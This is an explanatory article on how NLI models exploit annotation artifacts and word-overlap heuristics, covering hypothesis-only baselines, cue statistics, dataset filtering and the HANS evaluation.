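# Shortcut heuristics in language models: annotation artifacts and the HANS study

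## The inference task and how its data were made

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the second half of the 2010s, researchers treated it as one of the main tests of whether a language model understands English, and scores rose quickly. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) and *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) found that a model could often predict the answer from the second sentence alone. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) found that high-scoring models made errors on pairs of sentences that share their words but differ in meaning. Both findings have much to do with how people made the data.

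### One premise, three hypotheses

The first sentence of each pair is the premise, which the reader takes as true, and the second is the hypothesis. The task is to label the hypothesis *entailment* if it is definitely true given the premise, *neutral* if it might be true, and *contradiction* if it is definitely not true. Gururangan and colleagues illustrate the labels with this premise: "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

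| Label | Hypothesis | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | One woman and two men make three. |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Perhaps she is, but the premise gives no motive. |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Selling normally means taking money. |

The labels follow ordinary reading rather than strict logic, so "definitely" means what a sensible reader would conclude, with common knowledge allowed. Under strict logic, a seller could be taking no money because no customers have come yet.

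A harder problem is deciding whether the two sentences are about the same thing. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) give the example of a boat sinking in the Pacific in one sentence and a boat sinking in the Atlantic in the other. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if there may have been two boats. Neither assumption works for every pair. If every pair had to describe a single event, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court would contradict a sentence about somebody's lunch. Bowman and colleagues avoided most of this problem by having both sentences describe the same photograph.

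### Why it looked like a test of understanding

The argument for using NLI to evaluate text-understanding systems goes back at least to 2003, when Condoravdi, Crouch and colleagues proposed it in *Entailment, Intensionality and Text Understanding*. Suppose that no civilians died in a bombing according to one report, and two died according to another. A reader who misses the contradiction cannot have understood both reports. Condoravdi and colleagues therefore considered detecting entailment and contradiction a "minimal, necessary criterion" of understanding, but not a sufficient one, because understanding a text also means knowing what the world would be like if the text were true.

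They also raised the objection that drawing inferences might be only a symptom of understanding, as spots are of measles. Curing measles clears up the spots, but make-up also hides them, so their absence is poor evidence of a cure. They replied that drawing inferences seems to be part of understanding, not just a symptom of it. That is plausible for the general ability to draw inferences, but it is a weaker defence of any particular dataset. A dataset is only a sample of inferences, and the argument doesn't rule out getting that sample right without the general ability.

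NLI results were also easier to interpret than those from translation, dialogue or question answering. Those tasks need other difficult things besides understanding, so a bad result could have several causes. An NLI system only has to output one of three labels. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argue in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that the only hard part left is working out what the sentences mean, which includes handling quantifiers, tense, belief, possibility and ambiguity. Some researchers made a stronger claim, quoted by Poliak and colleagues, that solving NLI perfectly "entails human level understanding of language". That claim applies only to a perfect solution, and the systems of the time got most pairs right but a fair number wrong.

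### How workers wrote the sentences

Until 2015 the available datasets were too small to train a neural network. The Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, the best-known series, had fewer than a thousand examples each. Bowman and colleagues then released the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 sentence pairs.

The premises came from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions that crowd workers had earlier written for some 30,000 photographs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. A worker saw a caption without its photograph and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave the example answers "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running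 to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

Because workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every premise, the three labels came out almost exactly balanced. Workers started from a label and made up a sentence to fit it, hundreds of thousands of times in total. In much other annotation work, a person reads an existing text and decides which label fits. Poliak and colleagues call datasets made the first way "elicited" and those made the second way "judged". People who must invent many false captions quickly are likely to rely on a few ways of doing it. Bowman and colleagues had to warn workers against reusing one sentence under many captions, which they saw in a few cases. If a habit appears mostly with one label, it can be used to predict that label, and Gururangan and colleagues named such patterns annotation artifacts.

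SNLI's quality check covered about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set. Four more workers labeled each of these pairs without knowing the writer's label, and the majority of the five labels became the official, or "gold", label. Three or more of the five agreed in 98 percent of cases, and all five in 58 percent. The gold label matched the writer's own in 91 percent. This is good evidence that the labels are right, but it doesn't show whether the data contain artifacts. The checkers judged one pair at a time with both sentences in front of them, and a hypothesis can contain a telltale word and still have a correct label.

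Photo captions cover a narrow range of English, describing visible scenes with little about time, belief or what might happen. Williams and colleagues built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI) to widen that range. It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten kinds of American English, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides, magazine articles, fiction and the report of the 9/11 commission. The premises average 22 words, compared with 14 for the captions. The 387 workers used a different platform, and the wording of their instructions varied with the genre, but they still wrote one sentence that was definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

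MNLI soon became part of GLUE, a set of language tasks that laboratories used to compare their models. According to *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), MNLI was among the most popular benchmarks for language models until large language models became dominant, after which developers mostly stopped reporting NLI scores.

### What a score can and cannot tell apart

Models are usually scored by accuracy, the share of test pairs to which they give the gold label. To judge whether an accuracy is high, researchers usually compare it with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of a program that ignores its input and always gives the most frequent label. With three balanced labels, this baseline is about a third. It is 34.3 percent on SNLI and 35 to 37 percent on MNLI, depending on the portion of the data used. When Bowman and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction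 into a single "non-entailment" label, the SNLI baseline rose to 66 percent. An accuracy of 70 percent is therefore about twice the baseline on the three-label version of SNLI, but only four points above it on the two-label version.

Beating the baseline proves that a model has picked up something from the sentences. It leaves open what that something is.

The way researchers build test sets makes this worse. They usually collect all the pairs in one go, set some aside for testing and train on the rest. Such a test measures in-distribution generalization, meaning performance on new examples from the same source. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, write the condition as

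P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y),

where X is the input (here a sentence pair) and Y its label. The equation means that whatever goes together in the training data goes together equally often in the test data. If a quirk of the writing lets some simple rule label 60 percent of the training pairs correctly, the same rule will label about 60 percent of the test pairs correctly. Keeping the test pairs out of training guards against a model that has memorized its examples. It offers no protection against a quirk that both halves share. For that one needs an out-of-distribution test, for which P_train and P_test differ because somebody produced the test examples in another way.

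MNLI partly tests whether a model can handle text unlike its training data. Only five of its ten genres occur in the training data, and the test data are split into a "matched" half from those five and a "mismatched" half from the others. The two halves draw their premises from different genres, but workers wrote the hypotheses for both under the same procedure, so their writing habits can carry over from one to the other. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the strongest model scored 72.3 percent on the matched half and 72.1 percent on the mismatched half. That could mean that the model handled new genres well, or that much of what it had learned had little to do with genre.

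Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the general problem its usual name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding testing conditions. Of all possible rules, only some fit the training data, and some of those are overfitted and fail on new data from the same source. Shortcuts work on that new data but, unlike the intended solution, fail on data from other sources.

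An invented example shows why the ordinary test cannot distinguish comparing the two sentences from using a shortcut. Suppose that all the premises describe outdoor scenes, and that workers often wrote false hypotheses by placing the people at home. One rule compares the meanings of the two sentences, while another ignores the premise and gives "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains the word *home* and "entailment" otherwise.

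| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Output of the *home* rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boy is kicking a ball in the park. | The boy is at home. | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| A boy is kicking a ball in the park. | A child is playing. | Entailment | Entailment |
| Two women are rowing across a lake. | The women are at home. | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Two women are rowing across a lake. | There are people on the water. | Entailment | Entailment |
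| A man is cooking in his own kitchen. | The man is at home. | Entailment | Contradiction |
| A man is cooking in his own kitchen. | The man is swimming in a river. | Contradiction | Entailment |

Both rules score 100 percent on the four outdoor pairs and would do the same on another thousand pairs of that sort. The first rule also gets both kitchen pairs right, but the *home* rule gets both wrong.

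Real shortcuts are seldom this clean, but McCoy and colleagues point out that if a shallow rule is right often enough, training does little to push a model toward a better one, because it penalizes only wrong outputs. In practice, models with similar scores can also follow different rules. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the same model on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the random starting values of its final layer. All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on MNLI's development data, which served as the test, but their accuracy on one simple type of sentence pair from outside MNLI ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

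### The models

The experiments on shortcuts cover systems from about a decade of language technology. The simplest are word-counting classifiers such as fastText, which predict a label from the words and two-word sequences in a text and use almost no other information about word order. Recurrent networks process a sentence word by word, updating an internal summary after each one. Tree-based networks use a grammatical analysis to combine words into phrases and phrases into sentences.

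Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google introduced BERT, which mainly changed how models were trained. In pre-training, BERT learns to fill in hidden words in unlabeled text, using 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. In fine-tuning, researchers add one small output layer and continue training the whole network on labeled examples of a single task. The larger version of BERT reached 86.7 percent on matched MNLI, where the previous best had been 82.1.

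Large language models can perform tasks without fine-tuning. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used prompting, which meant giving GPT-3 a plain-language description of a task, and in some tests solved examples, without changing its weights. They preferred this method partly because they thought fine-tuned models' scores "may exaggerate actual performance on the underlying task", and they cited the work on annotation artifacts in support. A model that has not been fine-tuned on thousands of MNLI pairs has had less opportunity to learn the habits of MNLI's writers, although its pre-training text may have contained some of the pairs.

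Researchers still use MNLI to study such models. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave its sentence pairs to eight large language models and instructed them to answer in one word. The models' accuracy ranged from 67 to 89 percent, compared with 88 percent for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT that the researchers had fine-tuned on the task. Muse Glimmer 30B scored lowest, partly because it strongly favoured one of the three answer words regardless of the sentences.

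## Guessing the label without reading the premise

Nobody should be able to label an SNLI pair without seeing the premise, because the same hypothesis can be true, false or undecided depending on the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, the word-counting classifier, on hypotheses and their labels without the premises, then tested it on new hypotheses. If the workers' habits had not affected the wording of the hypotheses, this hypothesis-only model should have done no better than the majority baseline.

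| Test set | Majority baseline (%) | fastText, hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 |

Two other classifiers gave similar results. Some of the correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose that cues reveal the label for a share x of the SNLI pairs and the model guesses on the rest, with a one-in-three chance of being right. Then x + (1 − x)/3 = 0.67, so x is about half. The same calculation for matched MNLI gives a little under a third.

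### The words that give a label away

To find the cues, Gururangan and colleagues measured how strongly each word goes with each label, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. A PMI of zero means the word carries no information about the label. With three balanced labels, a word that occurs only in contradictions appears there three times as often as it would by chance, so its PMI is log 3, the highest possible value.

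A word that occurs only once in the data also reaches that maximum, so rare words would fill the list. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. A word seen three times, always in contradictions, then has a count of 103 for contradiction and 100 for each of the other two labels, which is very weak evidence. A word seen a thousand times, always in contradictions, has a count of 1,100 against 100 for each of the others.

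| Label | Some of the strongest cues | Likely habit of the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, at least, some | Replace a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, favorite, first, because | Add a detail, a reason or a purpose that the premise leaves open |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, sleeping, cat | Deny the premise, put the people to sleep or swap the dog for a cat |

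The length of a hypothesis is also a cue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60 percent of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Adding a detail to make a hypothesis neutral also makes it longer, while the quickest way to write an entailed one is to cut words from the premise.

Some of these habits match the two-dogs example in the workers' instructions. The entailed answer, "There are animals outdoors", contains two of the strongest entailment cues and leaves out the number of dogs, and the neutral answer ends in a purpose clause, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers. That is plausible, but they did not compare workers who had seen different examples. The example also can't explain why workers used negation in contradictions, because its own contradiction, about pets on a couch,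 contains none.

The classifier's score comes from many small cues, often short phrases, and no single word contributes much. Even the most frequent of SNLI's top five contradiction cues occurs in only 3.2 percent of the contradictions. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found in *HypoNLI* that 85.2 percent of the hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions. A classifier given only such phrases scored 64.4 percent on SNLI. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), the phrase "nobody is" always appears with the contradiction label.

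PMI also misses common words that lean only slightly toward one label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced it with a significance test:

z = (p̂ − 1/3) / √( (1/3 × 2/3) / n )

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, and p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label in question. If a word has one label 40 percent of the time, z is 1.4 after 100 occurrences but 14 after 10,000. Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5, because they were testing 28,000 words at once. Many more SNLI words passed it than a PMI ranking would suggest. The strongest neutral cues were "for" and "to", which introduce purposes. The test also implies that collecting more data in the same way makes the problem more visible, because a word's slight lean toward one label may look like noise in a small dataset but becomes a reliable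 cue in a large one.

### Ten datasets

Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using the recurrent network from a strong NLI system called InferSent. Three of the datasets were "recast", meaning that a program had converted them from datasets for other language tasks, and the rest were elicited or judged. The table gives test accuracy, except for the first two MNLI figures, which are for the matched development data.

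| Dataset | Type | Hypothesis only (%) | Majority baseline (%) | Best published, both sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 69.0 | 34.3 | 89.3 |
| MNLI | Elicited | 55.5 | 35.4 | 80.6 |
| SciTail | Judged | 66.6 | 60.0 | 77.3 |
| JOCI | Judged | 62.6 | 57.3 | none |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 85.3 | 85.3 | 92.2 |
| SICK | Judged | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
| MPE | Judged | 42.4 | 42.4 | 56.3 |
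| SPR | Recast | 86.6 | 65.4 | 80.6 |
| FN+ | Recast | 61.1 | 57.5 | 80.5 |
| DPR | Recast | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

The hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. The largest relative gains came on the two elicited datasets, as one would expect if the writing procedure causes the problem, but the model also beat the baseline on some of the judged and recast datasets. On SPR it even beat the best published system, which used both sentences.

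To look for telltale words, Poliak and colleagues used a simpler measure than PMI, the share of a word's occurrences that have a given label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

In SNLI, the score was 1.00 for "Nobody" with contradiction, 0.93 for "tall" with neutral, and 0.90 for "instrument" with entailment. Three of the ten contradiction words listed for SNLI are forms of "sleep" or "asleep". In MPE, where the hypothesis-only model gained nothing, the scores were much closer to even.

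FN+ has few such words, and its cue is grammar instead. Each pair consists of a sentence and a copy with one word replaced. If crowd workers had accepted the new word as a paraphrase, the pair became an entailment, as in "That is the way the system works" and "That is the way the framework works". If they had rejected it, the pair became a non-entailment, and the new sentence was often ungrammatical, such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 hypotheses by hand. Among those the model labeled correctly, 88 percent of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with 20 percent of the non-entailed ones. A model can use that difference to guess the label without using the meaning of either sentence.

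SPR's hypotheses instead come from templates about the participants in an event, such as whether they were aware of it or capable of feeling. The model correctly labeled "The campaign was sentient" as false and a similar sentence about experts as true. Neither label requires the premise, since campaigns never feel anything and experts do. This knowledge about the world would hold for sentences by any writer, whereas the link between "cat" and contradiction depends on workers who were looking at captions about dogs. The model failed on subjects such as "Some" or "Each side", which a reader can't judge without the premise. Poliak and colleagues accept that using world knowledge is a legitimate part of language understanding, but they consider the pairs that need the premise a more interesting test of inference, and an accuracy score doesn't separate the two kinds of success.

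The results on datasets where the hypothesis-only model showed no gain also need careful interpretation. In DPR, a premise such as "People raise dogs because they are obedient" comes with a hypothesis that replaces "they" with "dogs". The hypothesis repeats nearly the whole premise, so a reader who knows about dogs could often label it without seeing the premise. The hypothesis-only model stayed at chance, but so did the best published system that was given both sentences. The lack of gain may therefore be due more to weak models than to good data.

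### Easy and Hard pairs

Gururangan and colleagues next asked how much the leading NLI models' scores depended on the cues. They split each test set into Easy pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and Hard pairs, which it had not. They then trained three models on the ordinary training data, using both the premise and the hypothesis, and scored them on each part.

| Model | SNLI, all (%) | SNLI, Easy (%) | SNLI, Hard (%) | Matched MNLI, all (%) | Matched MNLI, Easy (%) | Matched MNLI, Hard (%) |
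|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

A model's overall score is the average of its Easy and Hard scores, weighted by the number of pairs in each set. Since 67 percent of SNLI's test pairs are Easy, DAM's overall score should be 0.67 × 92.4 + 0.33 × 69.4, or about 84.8, which is close to the actual 84.7. About two thirds of DAM's errors are on Hard pairs, which make up a third of the test.

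Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts", but their results support a weaker claim. FastText scores zero on the Hard pairs by construction, so a model that used only fastText's cues would also score zero there. DAM scored 69.4 percent, so it must have used something else as well. Simple inferences could also explain part of the gap between Easy and Hard scores. A pair may be Easy because the inference is simple, such as from "dog" to "animal", in which case even a model that ignored every cue would do better on the Easy pairs.

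Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by selecting SNLI test pairs in which every strongly predictive phrase in the hypothesis is associated with the wrong label. In one pair, a bare-chested man in the premise becomes "a gentleman with no chest hair" in the hypothesis. The correct label is entailment, but "no" usually appears with contradiction. DAM scored 62.1 percent on these pairs, compared with 97.8 percent on pairs whose phrases are all associated with the right label. RoBERTa scored 75.8 and 98.9 percent. The misleading pairs may be harder in other ways too, but drops of 23 to 36 points are difficult to explain if the models ignore the phrases. RoBERTa scored 82.7 percent on the original Hard set, so better models had closed part of the gap by 2020.

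### Can ignore the premise, or do ignore it?

A classifier trained on hypotheses alone has to rely on whatever cues they contain, but a model that sees both sentences can also use the premise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) states the accepted reading that a successful hypothesis-only baseline "shows that a cue exists, not that models use it".

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the situation to teaching a person from examples that allow cheating. The pupil has to cheat if the teacher hides the context, but may still learn the task properly when it is visible.

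To find out which had happened, they took SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model could label correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. They left the hypothesis and its cues unchanged. In one pair, the hypothesis has a little girl riding her ox in a desert. Moving her from a lush green field to the Sahara in the premise turns the contradiction into an entailment. A model that answers from the hypothesis would wrongly give the old label. They made 50 such edits for each possible change of label and used them to test an ordinary RoBERTa model trained on both sentences of SNLI pairs.

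| Old label | New label | Accuracy on the edited pair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78 |

The average is 73 percent, compared with 16 percent for a word-counting model that was also given both sentences, so RoBERTa plainly used the premise. But "they don't" in the title is too strong, because the model was wrong more often than right when a neutral pair became an entailment. A cue could mislead the model most in these cases, since a hypothesis full of added detail looks neutral even after the premise has been changed to supply that detail. Srikanth and Rudinger acknowledge that some strong cues overrode the premise. They call hypothesis-only results "agnostic warning signs", meaning that such results are reason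 to suspect a model of ignoring the premise but don't prove that it does.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, used a cruder edit that needs no hand-writing and got a less reassuring result. They took pairs that a model had labeled entailment or contradiction and replaced the premise with a random one from the same dataset. The two sentences are then unrelated, so the correct label should become neutral, as it did in all 50 MNLI pairs checked. Yet models fine-tuned on MNLI changed their answer in only 47 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the model. Models fine-tuned on RTE, a smaller dataset with weaker hypothesis cues, changed their answer in 97 to 100 percent of cases.

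The two studies differ in data as well as method. Elazar and colleagues had to leave out SNLI because so many of its captions describe men, women and dogs that a random premise often seems to describe the same person as the hypothesis. Their results are still compatible with those of Srikanth and Rudinger, because a model that combines evidence from both sentences would produce both. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises bore directly on the hypothesis, and RoBERTa's predictions mostly followed them. The random premises were irrelevant, which leaves the cues with more influence.

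The strength of the cues also doesn't determine how much a model will use them. On the reading-comprehension datasets that Elazar and colleagues tested, models given half the input did very well, yet models given the full input changed their answers more than 95 percent of the time when the other half changed. The remedy for MNLI was also simple. After they added randomly mismatched pairs, labeled neutral, to the training data, one model's score on their test rose from 71.5 to 99.7 percent with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Passing the test is limited evidence, though, because a model could pass by checking only whether the two sentences share words.

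### What a low score leaves open

A low hypothesis-only score doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by planting a cue in SNLI that a hypothesis-only test can't detect. They added one of three code words to each premise and one of three others to each hypothesis. When the premise contains A, for example, B in the hypothesis means entailment, D means neutral and F means contradiction. The other two premise code words change which label B, D and F indicate, so each code word on its own appears equally often with all three labels. A model that sees only one of the sentences therefore learns nothing from the codes, but a model that sees both can score 100 percent from the codes alone.

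They then looked for natural cues of this kind. A BERT model that saw only SNLI hypotheses scored 70.1 percent. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised the score to 74.6 percent. The extra 4.5 points are 15 percent of the Hard pairs, the 29.9 percent that the hypothesis-only model had missed, so calling a pair Hard means only that one particular classifier failed on it. One of the newly solved pairs has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the premise noun "camera". People in photo captions tend to smile at cameras, and similar training pairs were contradictions.

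Dataset makers still draw the conclusion that Feng and colleagues warned against. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21 to 29 percent, below the 33.3 percent expected from guessing, and concludes that the dataset "requires the model to reason over the premise-hypothesis pair". The scores are evidence against simple cues in the hypotheses, but not against cues that depend on both sentences.

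### Why deleting the Easy pairs does not clean a dataset

Gururangan and colleagues saw two problems with deleting the pairs whose labels can be guessed from the hypothesis alone. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, where it would become a cue that a pair is not a contradiction. Many Easy pairs are also good examples, and a model that never sees them may not learn, for instance, that a dog is an animal. No individual pair is faulty, because the problem is how often certain words appear with each label.

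Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, automated the deletion with AFLite, which needs no list of cues. It uses RoBERTa to turn each pair into a list of numbers, trains simple classifiers on random portions of the data and tests them on the rest. AFLite then deletes the pairs that the classifiers nearly always get right and repeats the process on the remaining pairs. In the strictest version, 92,000 of SNLI's 550,000 training pairs remained.

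| | Original SNLI (%) | After filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 48.5 |
| Humans | 88.1 | 77.8 |

The smaller training set explains little of RoBERTa's drop in accuracy, because RoBERTa still scored 88.3 percent when trained on 92,000 randomly chosen pairs. Filtering removed much of what the model had been exploiting, and training on a more lightly filtered version improved scores on several outside tests. But after filtering, a hypothesis-only model still labeled nearly half of the pairs correctly, and human accuracy fell by ten points. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have removed some pairs that were simply easy.

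Bowman helped create SNLI and later helped expose its artifacts. He and Dahl object to filtered test sets for a related reason in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021). Filtering can remove every example of a linguistic feature that the filtering model handles well. A new model could then handle that feature badly without scoring lower. It could also rank higher by making different errors from the filtering model, rather than fewer.

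A gentler method keeps every training pair but weights them differently. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) gave each pair a weight of roughly 1/P(label | hypothesis), so that a pair counts for less the more easily the hypothesis alone predicts its label. With one setting, a DIIN model trained on MNLI fell from 76.2 to 66.7 percent on matched MNLI but rose from 41.2 to 48.6 percent on JOCI, whose hypotheses came from automatic systems instead of crowd workers. MNLI's cues are misleading on JOCI, so the model did better there without them. It did worse on SNLI, whose hypotheses were written by crowd workers in much the same way as MNLI's.

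How far to take such balancing depends on what counts as an artifact. Gardner and colleagues argue that in a real test of understanding no single word should predict the label, since a competent reader knows that context can reverse any word's effect. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing only single words still allows shortcuts, while balancing every combination of words leaves a model nothing to learn. They give a tiny training set for judging whether a phrase is positive, in which "very good" and "not bad" are labeled positive and "very bad" and "not good" are labeled negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, but a model can still memorize the four phrases and then fail on "not very good". One could also balance pairs of words, then triples, and so on, but once every combination is balanced, the sentences no longer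 predict the labels at all.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance would be desirable. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader told only that someone received one should assume that person is happy. A model can apply this expectation without reading the premise, just as it can apply the expectation that a campaign cannot feel, and it is often right to do so.

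## HANS: a test for rules based on shared words

A hypothesis-only test can't detect a cue that depends on both sentences, and the simplest such cue is how many words they share. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on MNLI answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. They built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set on which a model that follows this rule gets exactly half the pairs wrong.

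### Three nested rules

HANS covers three versions of the rule, which McCoy and colleagues call heuristics.

| Heuristic | A premise entails... | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made up of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
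| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit in it, such as a clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The subsequence heuristic applies wherever the constituent heuristic does, because a clause in the premise is an unbroken run of words. The lexical overlap heuristic applies wherever either of the other two does, because an unbroken run contains only words from the premise. In the second row, "the actor danced" is an unbroken run but not a grammatical unit, because "the actor" is part of the phrase "near the actor" and the doctor is the one who danced.

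The heuristics are often right. "The judge was paid by the actor" does entail "The actor paid the judge". McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs to which each heuristic applies:

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Right where it applies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95 |

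Even the 261 contradicting pairs are weak evidence against the overlap rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis drops, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label these correctly by keeping the overlap rule and adding a second shallow rule, that a dropped negation means contradiction. That leaves 128 pairs, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". McCoy and colleagues expect the same imbalance in any NLI dataset that crowd workers write in this way, but they counted only MNLI.

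Together, these pairs make up 0.6 percent of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, which seems too few to influence a model much, but a looser version of the rule applies far more often. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) examined 5,000 MNLI pairs, balanced across the three labels. Among pairs that shared more than half of the shorter sentence's words, 54 percent were labeled entailment, compared with a third overall. A model that learns to treat shared words as evidence of entailment will be most confident when every word is shared.

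### Building the test

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five that produce entailed pairs and five that produce non-entailed ones. A program then filled in each of the 30 templates 1,000 times. One template for the subsequence heuristic is

The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V,

where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". To keep the heuristics apart, they made sure that no hypothesis in the overlap section was an unbroken run of the premise's words, and that none in the subsequence section was a complete grammatical unit.

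HANS also controls for two other reasons a model might label a pair correctly or incorrectly. If "The student read the book" were paired with "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis because books can't read. The nouns and verbs in HANS therefore combine plausibly in either order, which also removes most cues from the hypothesis alone. The other reason is unfamiliarity with how a verb is used. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can learn this only if it has seen "believed" followed by a whole clause. Every such verb in HANS appears at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each construction that the pair requires.

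HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. When the subject and object of a sentence are swapped, it is often unclear whether the new sentence is neutral or a contradiction. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge. McCoy and colleagues therefore counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment.

### Nearly always "entailment"

They trained four models on MNLI. DA, which Gururangan and colleagues call DAM, compares the words of the two sentences, ignoring word order. ESIM is a recurrent network, SPINN is a tree-based one, and the fourth is the smaller version of BERT. The last column is the average of the six HANS scores.

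| Model | MNLI (%) | Entailed: overlap / subsequence / constituent (%) | Non-entailed: overlap / subsequence / constituent (%) | HANS average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 | 50 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 | 55 |

BERT answered "entailment" for nearly every pair in HANS, which is correct for only half of them. Its average accuracy was therefore only slightly above the 50 percent expected from random guessing, even though its answers were very consistent.

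BERT's few successes were uneven. It scored 39 percent on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but zero on pairs that swapped the subject and object. It rejected about half of the hypotheses that repeated the clause after "if" or a similar word, but none of those that repeated the other clause. "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" doesn't establish that either event happened, so a reader who understood conditionals would reject both hypotheses.

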